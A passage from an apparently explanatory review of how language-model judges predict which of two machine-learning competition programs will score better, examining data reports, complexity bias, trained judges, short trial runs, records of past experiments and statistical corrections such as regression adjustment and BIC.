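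Finally, GPT-5.1 turns the log into a report. Zheng and colleagues prompt it to explain why each important statistic matters for modelling. It may discuss the advantages and risks of different kinds of model, but it must not say which is better, because a direct recommendation could bias the judge. They call the report "verified", but the human check happens before GPT-5.1 writes it, so the check covers the numbers but not the modelling advice.

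In the paper's example, the script counts how often each target value occurs, and the log shows the 91.5% to 8.5% split mentioned earlier. The report calls this a severe imbalance, adds that accuracy is not a suitable metric, and suggests the F1 score instead.

The F1 score combines the share of rare cases a model finds with the share of its rare-class predictions that are correct. In a dataset of 1,000 cases, 85 of them rare, a model that always predicts the common class is right 915 times, but its F1 score for the rare class is zero. Another model finds 60 of the 85 rare cases and wrongly flags 60 common ones. It is also right 915 times, so both models have 91.5% accuracy, but the second model's F1 score is 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 60 + 25), or about 0.59.

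This is sound advice for someone choosing a metric, but a judge comparing two competition programs must use the metric the competition has already fixed. The advice matters only if one of the programs uses accuracy internally, for example to decide when to stop training. The percentages also don't show the number of rare examples, which would be 85 in a dataset of a thousand and 85,000 in a dataset of a million.

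#### A report on patent phrases

The paper's sample report is more useful. The task is to rate how similar two short phrases from patents are, an "anchor" and a "target", and the training set has 32,825 such pairs. All the anchors in the test set also occur in the training set, but only about 29% of the targets do. A judge can use this difference in overlap to check whether a program relies on having seen the targets before.

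Other parts of the report are less reliable. One measure of shared spelling has a correlation of about 0.46 with the similarity score, and GPT-5.1 writes that surface overlap explains "a large portion" of the score. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, the measure explains 0.46², or about 21%, of the variance in the score, so the report gives the judge a stronger claim than the log supports.

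GPT-5.1 also writes that large sequence models may be underused on such short phrases. This counts against the larger model in a pair, though it isn't a recommendation. The judges did well on this task (76.4% accuracy for DeepSeek and 74.5% for GPT-5.1), but that doesn't show that the report was the reason.

For image and text tasks, the reports rely on metadata, such as image size, because the pipeline does not yet analyse the content of the images or text in depth. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation.

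### The instructions to the judge

The judge receives the report together with the task description and both programs. The prompt tells it to treat the description and the report as being as important as the code, and to explain how a property of the data supports the choice of method. For the patent task, the judge might reason that the phrases are short, so spelling carries much of the signal, and a program using character patterns therefore has an advantage.

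The prompt also bans what it calls the "complexity-wins" shortcut. The judge may not give greater depth, complexity or the use of attention as its only reason for choosing a program. If it uses such a reason, it must explain why the reason holds for this dataset and describe a situation where it would not.

Both instructions apply to the reasons the judge writes down. A judge could prefer the larger network at first sight and then find a fact in the report to justify the choice. For example, it could argue that skewed targets are hard to predict and so need a more expressive model. The ban is also one-sided, since the prompt has no rule against choosing a program merely because it is simple.

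Zheng and colleagues report no test without the ban, so the ban might reduce complexity bias, have no effect, or push the judge too far towards simple programs.

### How much does the report help?

Zheng and colleagues varied the information they gave the judge to find out which parts it uses. They tested it on all 18,438 pairs, and every condition included the task description and the code.

| Additional information | Accuracy |
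|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Context from an unrelated source | 56.8% |
| The statistics in the log | 59.0% |
| The full data report | 61.3% |

They also tried adding a few samples of the raw data, which brought no significant gain.

The full report increased the number of correct choices by about 850, or 4.6 percentage points, and removed roughly a tenth of the errors. To see whether luck could explain this, suppose the report changed the judge's choice in 30% of pairs. If the pairs were independent, the difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The whole gain would then be about eleven standard deviations, and each of the two steps, from code to statistics and from statistics to report, would be nearly six. But the pairs are not independent, because a program can appear in up to 49 of them. This dependence roughly tripled the standard deviation of the judges'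 overall accuracy. If it does the same here, the whole gain is still more than three standard deviations, but each step is less than two. The report probably helps, but it is less certain that the written explanation adds anything to the statistics.

The unrelated-context control suggests that the gain does not come from a longer prompt or a general reminder to think about data. But it is an easy test, because the judge may ignore statistics that obviously belong to another task. A wrong number in a report about the right dataset would be harder to detect and could do more damage.

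#### Words, numbers and second opinions

Zheng and colleagues think the report works better than the statistics alone because language models handle verbal descriptions better than numbers. That may be right, but the report, unlike the log, also contains GPT-5.1's views on modelling. DeepSeek may have gained from another strong model's opinion rather than from the verbal format.

GPT-5.1 also receives the task's name and description when it writes the report. The tasks are public Kaggle competitions, so any memory it has of what worked in them may influence what it presents as an implication of the statistics. One way to separate these explanations would be to have GPT-5.1 put the log into words without adding implications.

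#### Reports and reasoning

The report seems to help only if the judge reasons before answering. In the earlier comparison on 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek had the report but was right only 55.9% of the time when it answered without reasoning first. That is slightly below the 56.7% for code alone, although the latter figure is for a different set of pairs and seems to come from the reasoning mode. We can't tell whether the report adds anything when the judge doesn't reason, because there is no figure for direct answers without a report.

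Training on execution results may make the report less important, since Lee and colleagues' trained judge lost only 0.89 points of accuracy without it.

### Does higher accuracy mean less complexity bias?

The gain from the report shows that the judge uses facts about the data. But the gain, like overall accuracy, doesn't show whether the remaining errors favor complex solutions or simpler ones.

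In this invented example, the more complex program wins 50 of 100 pairs. As before, B is the share of errors towards complexity minus the share towards simplicity.

| Judge | Correct | Errors towards complexity | Errors towards simplicity | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 57 | 28 | 15 | +0.13 |
| Report corrects errors towards complexity | 61 | 24 | 15 | +0.09 |
| Report corrects errors towards simplicity | 61 | 28 | 11 | +0.17 |
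| Report makes the judge prefer simple programs | 61 | 12 | 27 | −0.15 |

The last three judges are equally accurate, but the report affects their bias differently. It reduces the bias a little in the second row, makes it worse in the third, and in the fourth replaces it with a slightly larger bias in the opposite direction. The published accuracies are consistent with all three outcomes.

Distinguishing them would not require new programs. Someone could count the judge's errors with and without the report, separately for pairs that the more complex program won and pairs that it lost. For now, the main published evidence about direction is two pairs that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail.

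### The question-and-answer task

In the first pair, from the Google QUEST question-and-answer competition, the judge correctly chose a LightGBM ensemble over a deep network with cross-attention. From the small number of examples (about 5,500) and the skewed targets described in the data report, it concluded that the network would probably overfit.

Neither fact alone is enough to make the choice. The risk of overfitting depends on how much of the network was pretrained, and skewed targets can distort the fit of regression trees too.

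Zheng and colleagues write that humans preferred the network because of a "bigger is better" bias. They do not report how many people judged the pair, their expertise, or whether they saw the data report. Without a sample of human judges, the case cannot show that the model resists complexity better than people do.

#### What won the real competition?

Human teams had already competed on this task in 2020, and the best of them used large ensembles of transformers. According to the winning team's description, *Google QUEST Q&A Labeling 1st place solution*, the team blended predictions from four kinds of pretrained transformer (two versions of BERT, one RoBERTa and one BART). It trained each kind five times on different parts of the data, producing 20 networks.

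It also continued BERT's pretraining on more text from Stack Exchange, the family of websites that the questions came from. It used the same text to create pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as extra training examples. This is one way to handle a small dataset without choosing a smaller model.

The team that came sixth out of 1,571 describes a similar approach in *Accurately Labeling Subjective Question-Answer Content Using BERT* (Towards Data Science). The team combined four transformers with another pretrained text model. The article mentions LightGBM on averaged word features as a typical non-neural method, but calls BERT the dominant algorithm in language competitions.

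A judge following the rule "5,500 examples, so use trees" would have rejected both of these designs. Its choice in this pair could still be right, because the winning teams had extra data and time to refine their models, and a hastily written network can easily lose to a competent LightGBM program. The case is evidence only about these two programs, not about small text datasets in general.

#### A detail worth more than it looks

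The competition scored predictions by Spearman's rank correlation, so only their order mattered. Many examples had identical targets because each target was the average of a few people's ratings. A model that gives these examples slightly different predictions ranks them arbitrarily, which lowers its score. Rounding the predictions can restore the ties.

Rounding raised the sixth-place team's score on its own validation data by about 0.05. That gain took a few lines of code and equals about a tenth of the winning team's public leaderboard score of 0.469. If only one of the two programs in Zheng and colleagues' example rounded its predictions, that could have mattered as much as the choice between a network and trees.

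The sixth-place team also found that several answers often belonged to the same question. An ordinary random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the validation data, which makes the validation score too optimistic. The team therefore kept all answers to a question together. The number of distinct questions would be useful in a data report, because the judge could use it to decide whether to trust a program's validation method.

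#### One pair out of 1,224

The QUEST task has 1,224 pairs, and DeepSeek was right in 63.9% of them, so it got about 440 wrong. Three of the 50 programs are labelled as cross-attention networks and three as LightGBM, which gives nine possible pairs of a cross-attention network and a LightGBM program. The paper discusses only one of these pairs, and the example would be more informative if we knew how the judge did on the other eight.

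### The salt deposits

The second pair comes from the TGS competition to mark salt deposits in seismic images. The judge chose a standard U-Net over a Vision Transformer, arguing mainly that enlarging the images from 101 by 101 pixels to the transformer's 224 by 224 would destroy fine detail.

The winning team also chose U-Nets, so the judge's preference looks reasonable. But *Semi-Supervised Segmentation of Salt Bodies in Seismic Images* (Babakhin, Sanakoyeu and Kitamura, 2019) reports that the team also enlarged the images, doubling each side to 202 pixels and then padding to 256. Their method came first among 3,234 competitors, so enlarging the images cannot be very harmful in itself.

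Enlarging the images may even help this transformer, which divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each one as a unit. When an image is enlarged from 101 to 224 pixels per side, each square covers about seven original pixels in each direction, so the transformer processes the image in finer pieces than it would at the original size.

A stronger argument for the U-Net is that it was designed to label individual pixels. It passes detailed information from its early layers directly to its later ones, while the transformer has to reconstruct exact boundaries from squares about seven pixels wide. The judge seems to have made a good choice for a partly mistaken reason, and that choice would count as a success in a study that measured only accuracy.

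#### Complexity within the right family

The winning U-Nets differed greatly from the standard design. Babakhin and colleagues replaced the first half of each network with a pretrained image model and added several attention mechanisms. They had only 4,000 labelled images, fewer examples than in the QUEST task, and also trained on pseudo-labels for 18,000 unlabelled images. In each round of training, they averaged the predictions of 40 saved models.

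One saved version of a single network scored 0.868, which would have placed 200th. Averaging predictions from several versions and training for longer raised the score to 0.885, enough for 51st place. Adding pseudo-labels and a second kind of network raised it to 0.896, enough for first place.

The right decision here is to choose a design suited to marking pixels and then make it more complex. A judge that learned only "prefer the plain U-Net" from this case would reject most of the winners' improvements. The competition's results don't show how well a Vision Transformer would have done, because researchers had not yet introduced it.

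Zheng and colleagues don't report a sample of human judges for this case either, and write only that human intuition "might favor" the transformer. The task has four programs labelled as Vision Transformers and ten labelled as U-Nets, which makes 40 possible pairs with one of each. Over all 880 pairs, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 57.9%, a little higher than DeepSeek's.

### A data card for newer models

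A more recent study by Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, found less benefit from describing the data. They asked five frontier models to predict how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a program's score.

Three of the models proposed and implemented 288 ideas on eight MLE-bench tasks, starting from a program with a middling score. For half of the ideas, the models were prompted to propose a plausible change that would make the score worse, so that the collection would contain both successes and failures. Each predictor then received the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact changes to the code.

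The main measure, R², is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results account for. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The table also shows how often each model correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall.

| Model | R² | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
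| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

These figures cover 269 ideas, after excluding 19 with failed runs or unusable predictions. The percentages are much higher than the 61.5% in Zheng and colleagues' study, but the task is different. Here the predictor knows the current score and considers one change at a time, and some of the changes were meant to hurt performance.

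Bansal and colleagues then added a "data card" describing the data, together with the first 20 rows. Only Claude Opus 5.5's predictions improved. Most of the differences were within the error bars, and even for Opus the only gain clearly larger than the noise was the total gain from adding both the code changes and the data card to the idea.

More reasoning had a clearer effect. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable and from 0.28 to 0.38 for Astra. R² hardly changed for the two weaker models.

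#### Why did the data card help so little?

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Bansal and colleagues' predictors already had a working program and its score, which reveal a lot about a dataset. For example, if a simple linear model scores well, the patterns in the data are probably not very complicated. Zheng and colleagues' judges had no scores, so the report had more to add.

The two studies also added different information. The newer study's twenty rows resemble the raw samples that made no significant difference in the earlier one, while GPT-5.1's reports were written to draw out consequences for modelling. With 269 ideas, the newer study could also easily miss a small improvement.

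Two examples from the study suggest that a judge can have a fact without working out what it implies. In one, the task was to predict whether a request for free pizza on Reddit would succeed, and the proposed change added a column recording whether the giver's username was known. A known giver is a strong sign that somebody gave a pizza, and the change improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations of the changes measured on that task. Given the same information, Opus predicted a gain of 2.96 and Kimi K3 predicted a fall of 0.54, so only Opus seems to have inferred the link between a known giver and a successful request.

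In the other example, a dog-breed identification task, Opus wrongly rejected a simplification. The idea was to start the network from a classifier with ten times stronger regularization, the penalty that keeps a model's weights small. The description even included the argument that this would suit the data, which had 2,048 correlated features and relatively few labelled examples per breed. GPT-6 Astra had proposed the change expecting it to do harm, and Opus predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

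So a strong model can read the relevant fact and its implication and still get the direction wrong. This is one example from one run, and Bansal and colleagues did not sort their ideas by whether they made a program simpler or more complex. They have released the dataset, so others could sort the ideas this way and check whether models overrate additions such as a second classifier and underrate changes such as stronger regularization.

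### Could the report create a bias towards simplicity?

A judge that reads "only 5,500 examples" may switch from the rule of thumb "deeper is better" to another, "small datasets call for tree-based models". Neither rule assesses whether a model suits the particular dataset. In empirical comparisons, sample size only weakly predicts which kind of model does better, and pretrained transformers are often the best choice on small tables.

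Several features of Zheng and colleagues' set-up could encourage such a rule, though they don't prove that the judge overuses it. The prompt forbids the judge from arguing that a solution is better because it is more complex, but not from arguing that it is better because it is simpler. The sample report includes a caution about large models, and in both detailed cases the judge rejects the more sophisticated design.

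The QUEST programs would be good for testing this. Eight are based on trees and 39 on neural networks, which makes up to 312 mixed pairs. Researchers could run the judge on these pairs with and without the report. If the report helps the judge weigh the evidence, accuracy should rise both where trees won and where networks won. If it just makes the judge favor trees, accuracy should rise in the first group and fall in the second.

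#### What other kinds of added context do

Research on other judging tasks shows that context meant to help a judge can cause new errors. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models as judges on 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 areas, including code and open questions. The models scored the answers with and without two aids, a reference answer and a rubric (a list of scoring criteria).

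The researchers then had a language model rewrite the weaker answer in each pair to exploit the reference or the rubric. For example, the rewritten answer might copy the reference's structure and key words without being any better. The table shows how much the help changed accuracy, averaged over the six judges.

| Help given to the judge | Ordinary pairs (points) | Pairs with a rewritten weaker answer (points) |
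|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Rubric | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Providing a reference improved judgements of ordinary answers but slightly worsened judgements of answers rewritten to resemble a reference. The rewriting reduced accuracy on those answers much more than the reference did. Even without a reference, average accuracy was about eight points lower on the rewritten answers than on ordinary ones.

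With a reference, the three reasoning models lost an average of 2.2 points on the rewritten pairs, compared with 0.8 for the other three, though DeepSeek-R1 alone accounted for two thirds of the reasoning models' loss. This is a reason for some caution about Zheng and colleagues' result, because their judge benefited from the report only when it reasoned.

Li and colleagues did not test data reports, and a set of statistics is less of a template to copy than a reference answer. Still, data reports could plausibly lead to biases similar to two of those they identify.

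The first is format bias, in which a judge rewards an answer for looking like the reference. An agent that has seen the dataset's statistics might add comments to its program saying it is "robust to small, skewed data". A judge given a report with the same statistics could mistake these comments for evidence that the program suits the data, even if the code does nothing to handle size or skew.

The second, which Li and colleagues call criteria loophole bias, is that judges with a rubric tend to overlook qualities the rubric leaves out. They tested this in creative writing by changing stories in ways the rubric did not cover and counting how often the score rose by at least half a point. For DeepSeek-V3, this happened in 15% of cases, compared with 7% for unchanged stories. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the figures were 29% and 19%.

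A data report could narrow a judge's attention in the same way. In the QUEST case, the facts about size and skew directed attention to overfitting. Neither fact would prompt a judge to check whether a program rounds its predictions.

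## What else makes the judgement better?

A data report describes the dataset but not how any program has performed on it. Judges improve much more when they can learn from results. Training on past results raised one judge's pairwise accuracy by about 25 points, and five-minute trial runs raised another's by about 14, compared with fewer than five for the data report. None of these studies compared complexity bias before and after, so it is unclear whether the bias also fell. Statistical methods can control for complexity directly, but researchers have mostly applied them to other problems, such as the length of chatbot answers.

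### Training on real results

Lee and colleagues trained a judge called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs from Zheng and colleagues' collection. They started from Kev-9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model built to choose between short options. ForeCritic reads the task description, the data report and both programs, then gives the probability that each program will win, without writing any reasoning. Lee and colleagues varied the order of the two programs during training so that the judge could not rely on position. Training took 4.2 hours on eight graphics processors.

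The training minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the actual winner. The loss is 0.11 if the judge gave the winner 90% and 2.30 if it gave the winner 10%, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for Kev-9B before training. But the collection has only 895 programs, so many programs in the test pairs had also appeared in training, paired with different programs. The first two accuracies in this table are calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

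| Programs in the test pair | Pairs | ForeCritic's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both appeared in training | 6,442 | 81.5% |
| One appeared in training | 5,495 | 77.7% |
| Neither appeared in training | 501 | 71.5% |

If a program beat most of its rivals in training, the judge can learn to favour it in later comparisons. An agent's newly written programs have no such history, so 71.5% is the better estimate of ForeCritic's accuracy inside an agent. Training still helped a great deal on the pairs behind that figure, since Kev-9B got only 48.1% of them right.

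All 26 tasks also appeared in training, so ForeCritic may have learned which kinds of program do well on each dataset. That could explain why it lost only 0.89 points without the data report. The report might matter more for an unfamiliar dataset. The closest test of this used 91 pairs from ten tasks, nine of them new to ForeCritic. ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of judgements, against 63.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answering without reasoning, but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

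#### Does this training reduce complexity bias?

Lee and colleagues measured an improvement in ForeCritic's accuracy but did not break it down by complexity. In principle, the training should correct a consistent preference. If a judge gives the more complex program an average 60% probability of winning, but it wins only 51% of the time, lowering those probabilities reduces the loss. But this works only for the kinds of program in the training data.

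A judge with perfect probabilities can still have a nonzero B. Suppose the more complex program wins 60% of the pairs on some task, and a judge can't tell from the code which pairs those are. The most accurate judge gives the more complex program a 60% probability of winning every time and always picks it, so its B is +0.40. If a judge reports probabilities, it is also worth comparing the average probability it gives the more complex program with how often that program wins.

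ForeCritic's probabilities are accurate enough overall to make this comparison worthwhile. It gave one program a probability of at least 90% in 38.3% of pairs, and it was right in 95.2% of those pairs. The probabilities could still be systematically too high for complex programs and too low for simple ones.

Wen and colleagues tested their judge of research ideas for sensitivity to complexity only after training it, so the results do not show whether training reduced the bias.

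Training judges to reason has worked less well than training them on the results alone. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was 77.0% accurate when trained only to name the winner, but 48.0% accurate when trained on examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports a smaller gap for an eight-billion-parameter model, 71.4% with reasoning and 77.1% without. That paper also reports that its models were robust to length bias, but this doesn't rule out complexity bias, because a short description can describe a complex method.

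### What can reasoning add?

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge cannot gain evidence by reasoning about how a program would run. Suppose that, given everything the judge can read, program A has a 70% chance of beating program B. A judge that picks A with probability π is right with probability

**0.7π + 0.3(1 − π).**

If program A has a 0.7 probability of winning given the judge's inputs, the judge's expected accuracy on that pair is at most 0.7, which it reaches by always picking A. Reasoning can change π, the probability that the judge picks A, but it can't change the 0.7, because the judge reasons from the same inputs and has not seen either program run. Over many pairs, the highest possible accuracy is the average of each pair's larger winning probability. Lee and colleagues prove this for any number of candidates and any amount of reasoning.

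Reasoning can still be useful under the theorem. The product of two large numbers depends only on the numbers, but most people still have to work it out. A judge well below the ceiling can get closer by working through the code, which may be why reasoning helped DeepSeek and the three strongest models that Bansal and colleagues tested. In Lee and colleagues' own test, reasoning added only 0.3 points, but the judge was a nine-billion-parameter model with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

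The theorem also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. It applies equally to ForeCritic, which can only make better use of the available inputs. Raising the ceiling requires new information about the pair, such as a fact about the data, the score of a similar program or the result of a trial run.

Lee and colleagues also argue against predicting a program's whole output before choosing. Most of a training log consists of progress messages, so a model could learn to predict logs well but still predict the final score badly. They prove that predicting the whole output can make a model choose the worse program every time, but the proof covers only a deliberately restricted kind of model.

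Ko and colleagues found that predicting a program's output can still help. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 497,056 executed programs to predict error messages, logs and validation scores. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs on the same tasks, compared with 41.1% for the best untrained model. Using these predictions raised an agent's average performance by up to 22.1% and reduced the time it spent running programs.

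An agent can use a predicted error message to fix a bug, which it could not do with only a preference between two programs. But the score predictions may be too coarse to compare programs with similar scores. Ko and colleagues counted a predicted score as correct if it was within 5% of the real one, but in one of Zheng and colleagues' agent runs, all the programs scored within about 2% of each other. Ko and colleagues did not measure complexity bias.

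### How much is a more accurate judge worth?

An agent with a poor judge could try to compensate by writing more candidates. Lee and colleagues estimate how many it would need, assuming that the candidates' true scores and the judge's ratings both follow bell curves. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the judge's pairwise accuracy is

**accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.**

When the judge picks its favourite of K candidates, the expected gain over an average candidate is

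**gain = ρ × σ × e(K),**

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and e(K) is the expected largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. For eight candidates, e(K) is about 1.42.

A judge with 61.5% accuracy has a ρ of 0.35, and one with 79.4% accuracy has a ρ of 0.80. With eight candidates, the weaker judge gains 0.50 standard deviations and the stronger one gains 1.14. To match that gain, the weaker judge needs 907 candidates, which give an e(K) of 3.21.

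Lee and colleagues present this as an idealized calculation. Real scores have limits, and writing 907 programs takes time and computation. The two accuracies also come from different test sets, and ForeCritic had seen many of the programs in its test pairs before. If we use its accuracy on pairs of new programs, 71.5%, the same formulas give about 100 candidates instead of 907.

Writing more candidates could also magnify a complexity bias. Suppose complexity is unrelated to quality but has a correlation of 0.2 with the judge's ratings. By the same formula, the highest-rated of eight candidates is on average 0.28 standard deviations more complex than a typical candidate. With 907 candidates, the difference is 0.64 standard deviations.

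Lee and colleagues also put ForeCritic into three agents and ran each once on ten tasks. In AIDE, it replaced the runs that normally guide the search, and the average time per task fell from 53 minutes to 12, while the average score hardly changed, from 0.600 to 0.599. In ForeAgent, where it replaced another judge, the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.607. The time saving is much clearer than the effect on quality, because the average scores mix metrics where higher is better with a few where lower is better.

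### Scores from the current search

Once an agent has run a few programs, their scores are evidence about which methods suit the dataset. Foster and colleagues give the judge as many earlier programs from the same search as fit in its prompt, with their validation scores.

They tested this on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier agent runs on image, video and audio tasks, leaving out near-ties. The judge had to pick the program that led to the better test score after the agent had continued improving it. This differs from asking which program scores better now, so the accuracies are not directly comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues.

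| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 after reading the reasoning of all three | 69.4% |

Accuracy rose as the judge saw more earlier programs. Judges that cited at least five different scores from those programs in their reasoning were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for those that cited none. Part of this gap may arise because some pairs closely resemble earlier programs, which makes them easier to judge and gives the judge more to cite.

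Accuracy was 64.7% when the reasoning discussed model architecture and 67.3% when it did not. Impressive designs may mislead judges, or pairs with different architectures may simply be harder to judge. The analysis also does not show whether the judge had argued for the more complex design or the simpler one.

### Short trial runs

Foster and colleagues also built a judge that can run small experiments before choosing between two programs. An agent receives both programs, the training data and a graphics processor. It writes and runs simplified versions of the programs, then reports the results. The judge bases its choice on these reports.

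With GPT-5, accuracy rose to 78.5% with five minutes for experiments, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. The agent tended to stop too early, so the researchers told it that it had 45 minutes when it had five, which improved accuracy.

They then tested both kinds of judge inside a full agent, using the smaller model Qwen3.6-27B. The agent had 24 hours for each of 20 text and table tasks and repeated each task ten times. At each step it wrote 15 candidates and ran one. A score of 0 is the worst result by any agent on the benchmark, and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark appeared.

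| How the agent chose a candidate | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Judge with past scores | 0.711 |
| Judge with five-minute experiments | 0.729 |
| Best validation score after running all 15 | 0.748 |
| Best test score after running all 15 | 0.759 |

The last two rows are upper limits that no real agent could reach in 24 hours, because only the chosen program's run counted towards that time. The five-minute experiments achieved 70% of the possible gain from choosing by validation score. Both judges matched the random agent's final score in about 15 hours.

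The advantage was less consistent than these averages suggest. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either judge had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50%.

#### Could trial runs favour simple models?

To finish in five minutes, the agents often trained on a sample of the data, removed ensembles or trained for fewer epochs (passes through the data). Experiments on the full data predicted the winner more reliably than experiments on a sample. Predictions were also less accurate when the agent removed either the schedule for adjusting the learning rate or the data augmentation, which creates varied copies of the training examples.

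Training on a sample probably favours simple models. In the earlier linear regression example, the model with 100 predictors had an error of 1.02 when trained on all 5,500 examples, compared with 1.20 for the model with 10. On a 5% sample of 275 examples, the same formula gives 1.58 for the larger model and 1.25 for the smaller one. Anyone choosing by a trial run on that sample would therefore pick the wrong model, because the simpler one does better with so little data.

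Running the trial at two sample sizes would help. With 550 examples, both models have an error of about 1.22. The larger model had a higher error than the smaller one with half as many examples, which suggests that it would have the lower error on the full data.

Other shortcuts could favour either simple or complex solutions. Removing an ensemble takes away the benefit of its extra complexity, and stopping training early can favour a small network, because a large one trained from scratch may need many epochs to overtake it. But stopping early can also hide later overfitting, which favours the larger network. Trial runs improved accuracy and agent scores, but Foster and colleagues did not report whether the errors favoured simple or complex programs, so the effect on complexity bias is unknown.

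Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, show how misleading early results can be. They trained a set of models in which a code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. Picking the run that was ahead at that point was right in 46% of 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which also received a description of the change, ordered all 36 correctly. The pairs came from one set of runs, so these figures don't estimate typical accuracy. The result still suggests that a judge should see the code as well as trial-run results, especially when one program has parts that start to help only late in training.

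### Records of past experiments

Past results can help even when they come from other projects. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. Each record describes a starting system, a change to it and the resulting gain or loss. They put some of the records in Claude Opus 5's prompt and asked the model to predict the effects of changes it had not seen.

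Records from the same system raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77 across five systems. If the gains follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a rise in pairwise accuracy from about 68% to 79%. Records from other systems helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across a partly different set of five systems.

The records helped far more than extra reasoning. On one system, increasing reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. All 13 models that Wang and colleagues tried on this system improved with records, and the worst model with them beat the best model without them. This fits Lee and colleagues' theorem, since records, unlike reasoning, add information.

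Simple statistical methods also benefited from the records, but they could not detect when an old result no longer applied. For example, one method averages the results of similar past changes. It predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a network's weights, would improve a system called Nanochat by 0.018, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Even without records, the language model predicted that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035.

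Zhao and colleagues found a similar benefit when predicting how a training run would continue. Adding related past runs to the prompt reduced the error on loss curves by 39%.

Records of past experiments could plausibly correct a complexity bias. If five larger networks have failed on a dataset, for example, the records give the judge evidence against a sixth. Records could also create a bias if they contain mostly successful additions. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of failed experiments. Their results cover accuracy and the selection of better experiments, but not complexity bias, because they did not classify the changes by complexity.

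### Controlling for complexity directly

Researchers have developed several ways to stop a judge's preference for long answers from distorting comparisons. With some changes, these methods could also work for a preference for complex solutions.

The simplest method is to compare only items that match on the feature that might bias the judge. *reWordBench* (2025) did this for length by keeping only pairs of answers that differed by at most three tokens. This left 100 to 250 pairs per setting, so a win rate has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points. Comparing programs of equal complexity would measure how well a judge does when complexity can't influence its choice, but not whether it prefers complex programs.

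#### Regression adjustment

Regression can use all the pairs. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a regression to predict which of two chatbots' answers a judge will prefer. The regression has separate terms for the chatbots' ability, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, as *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often each chatbot would win if the answers were equally long.

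This adjustment raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. It also reduced "gameability" from 26% to 10%. Gameability measures how much a chatbot's win rate depends on whether it is told to give long or short answers.

Setting a complexity term to zero would be a mistake for machine-learning programs, because real complexity sometimes improves the score. The known test scores allow a better correction. Researchers could ask a judge for its probabilities on many pairs and fit

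**log-odds that the more complex program wins = a + b × (judge's log-odds for that program),**

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If a is zero and b is one, the probabilities need no correction. If b is one and a is negative, the judge overrates complex programs.

Suppose a is −0.4 and b is 1. If the judge gives the complex program a 55% probability, its log-odds are 0.20. The correction lowers them to −0.20, or 45%, so the choice switches to the simpler program. If the judge gives the complex program 80%, the corrected probability is 73% and the choice stays the same. No published study appears to report this correction for judges of machine-learning programs.

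Any such regression needs enough variety in the data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that length control can give bad estimates if a chatbot's answers are nearly all long, because there are too few short ones to compare them with. Similarly, if every neural network in a collection is complex and every tree model is simple, regression cannot separate a preference for networks from a preference for complexity.

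#### Penalties on the number of parameters

Other methods act on the choice of model after training. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

**BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L),**

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of examples and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the training data. The model with the lowest BIC wins. With 2,000 examples, each extra parameter adds 7.6 to the BIC, so it has to improve the fit by at least that much.

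BIC can be too strict when the goal is prediction. In the same regression, with 2,000 examples, the 90 extra predictors add 684 to the penalty but improve the fit by only about 457, so BIC selects the smaller model. The larger model would predict better, with an error of 1.05 against 1.21. The larger model predicts better once there are 551 examples, but BIC doesn't select it until there are about 3,500.

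BIC also depends on the parameter count, so it would penalize TabPFN-3.5 for 220 million parameters even though the model fits none of them to the new table.

#### The one-standard-error rule

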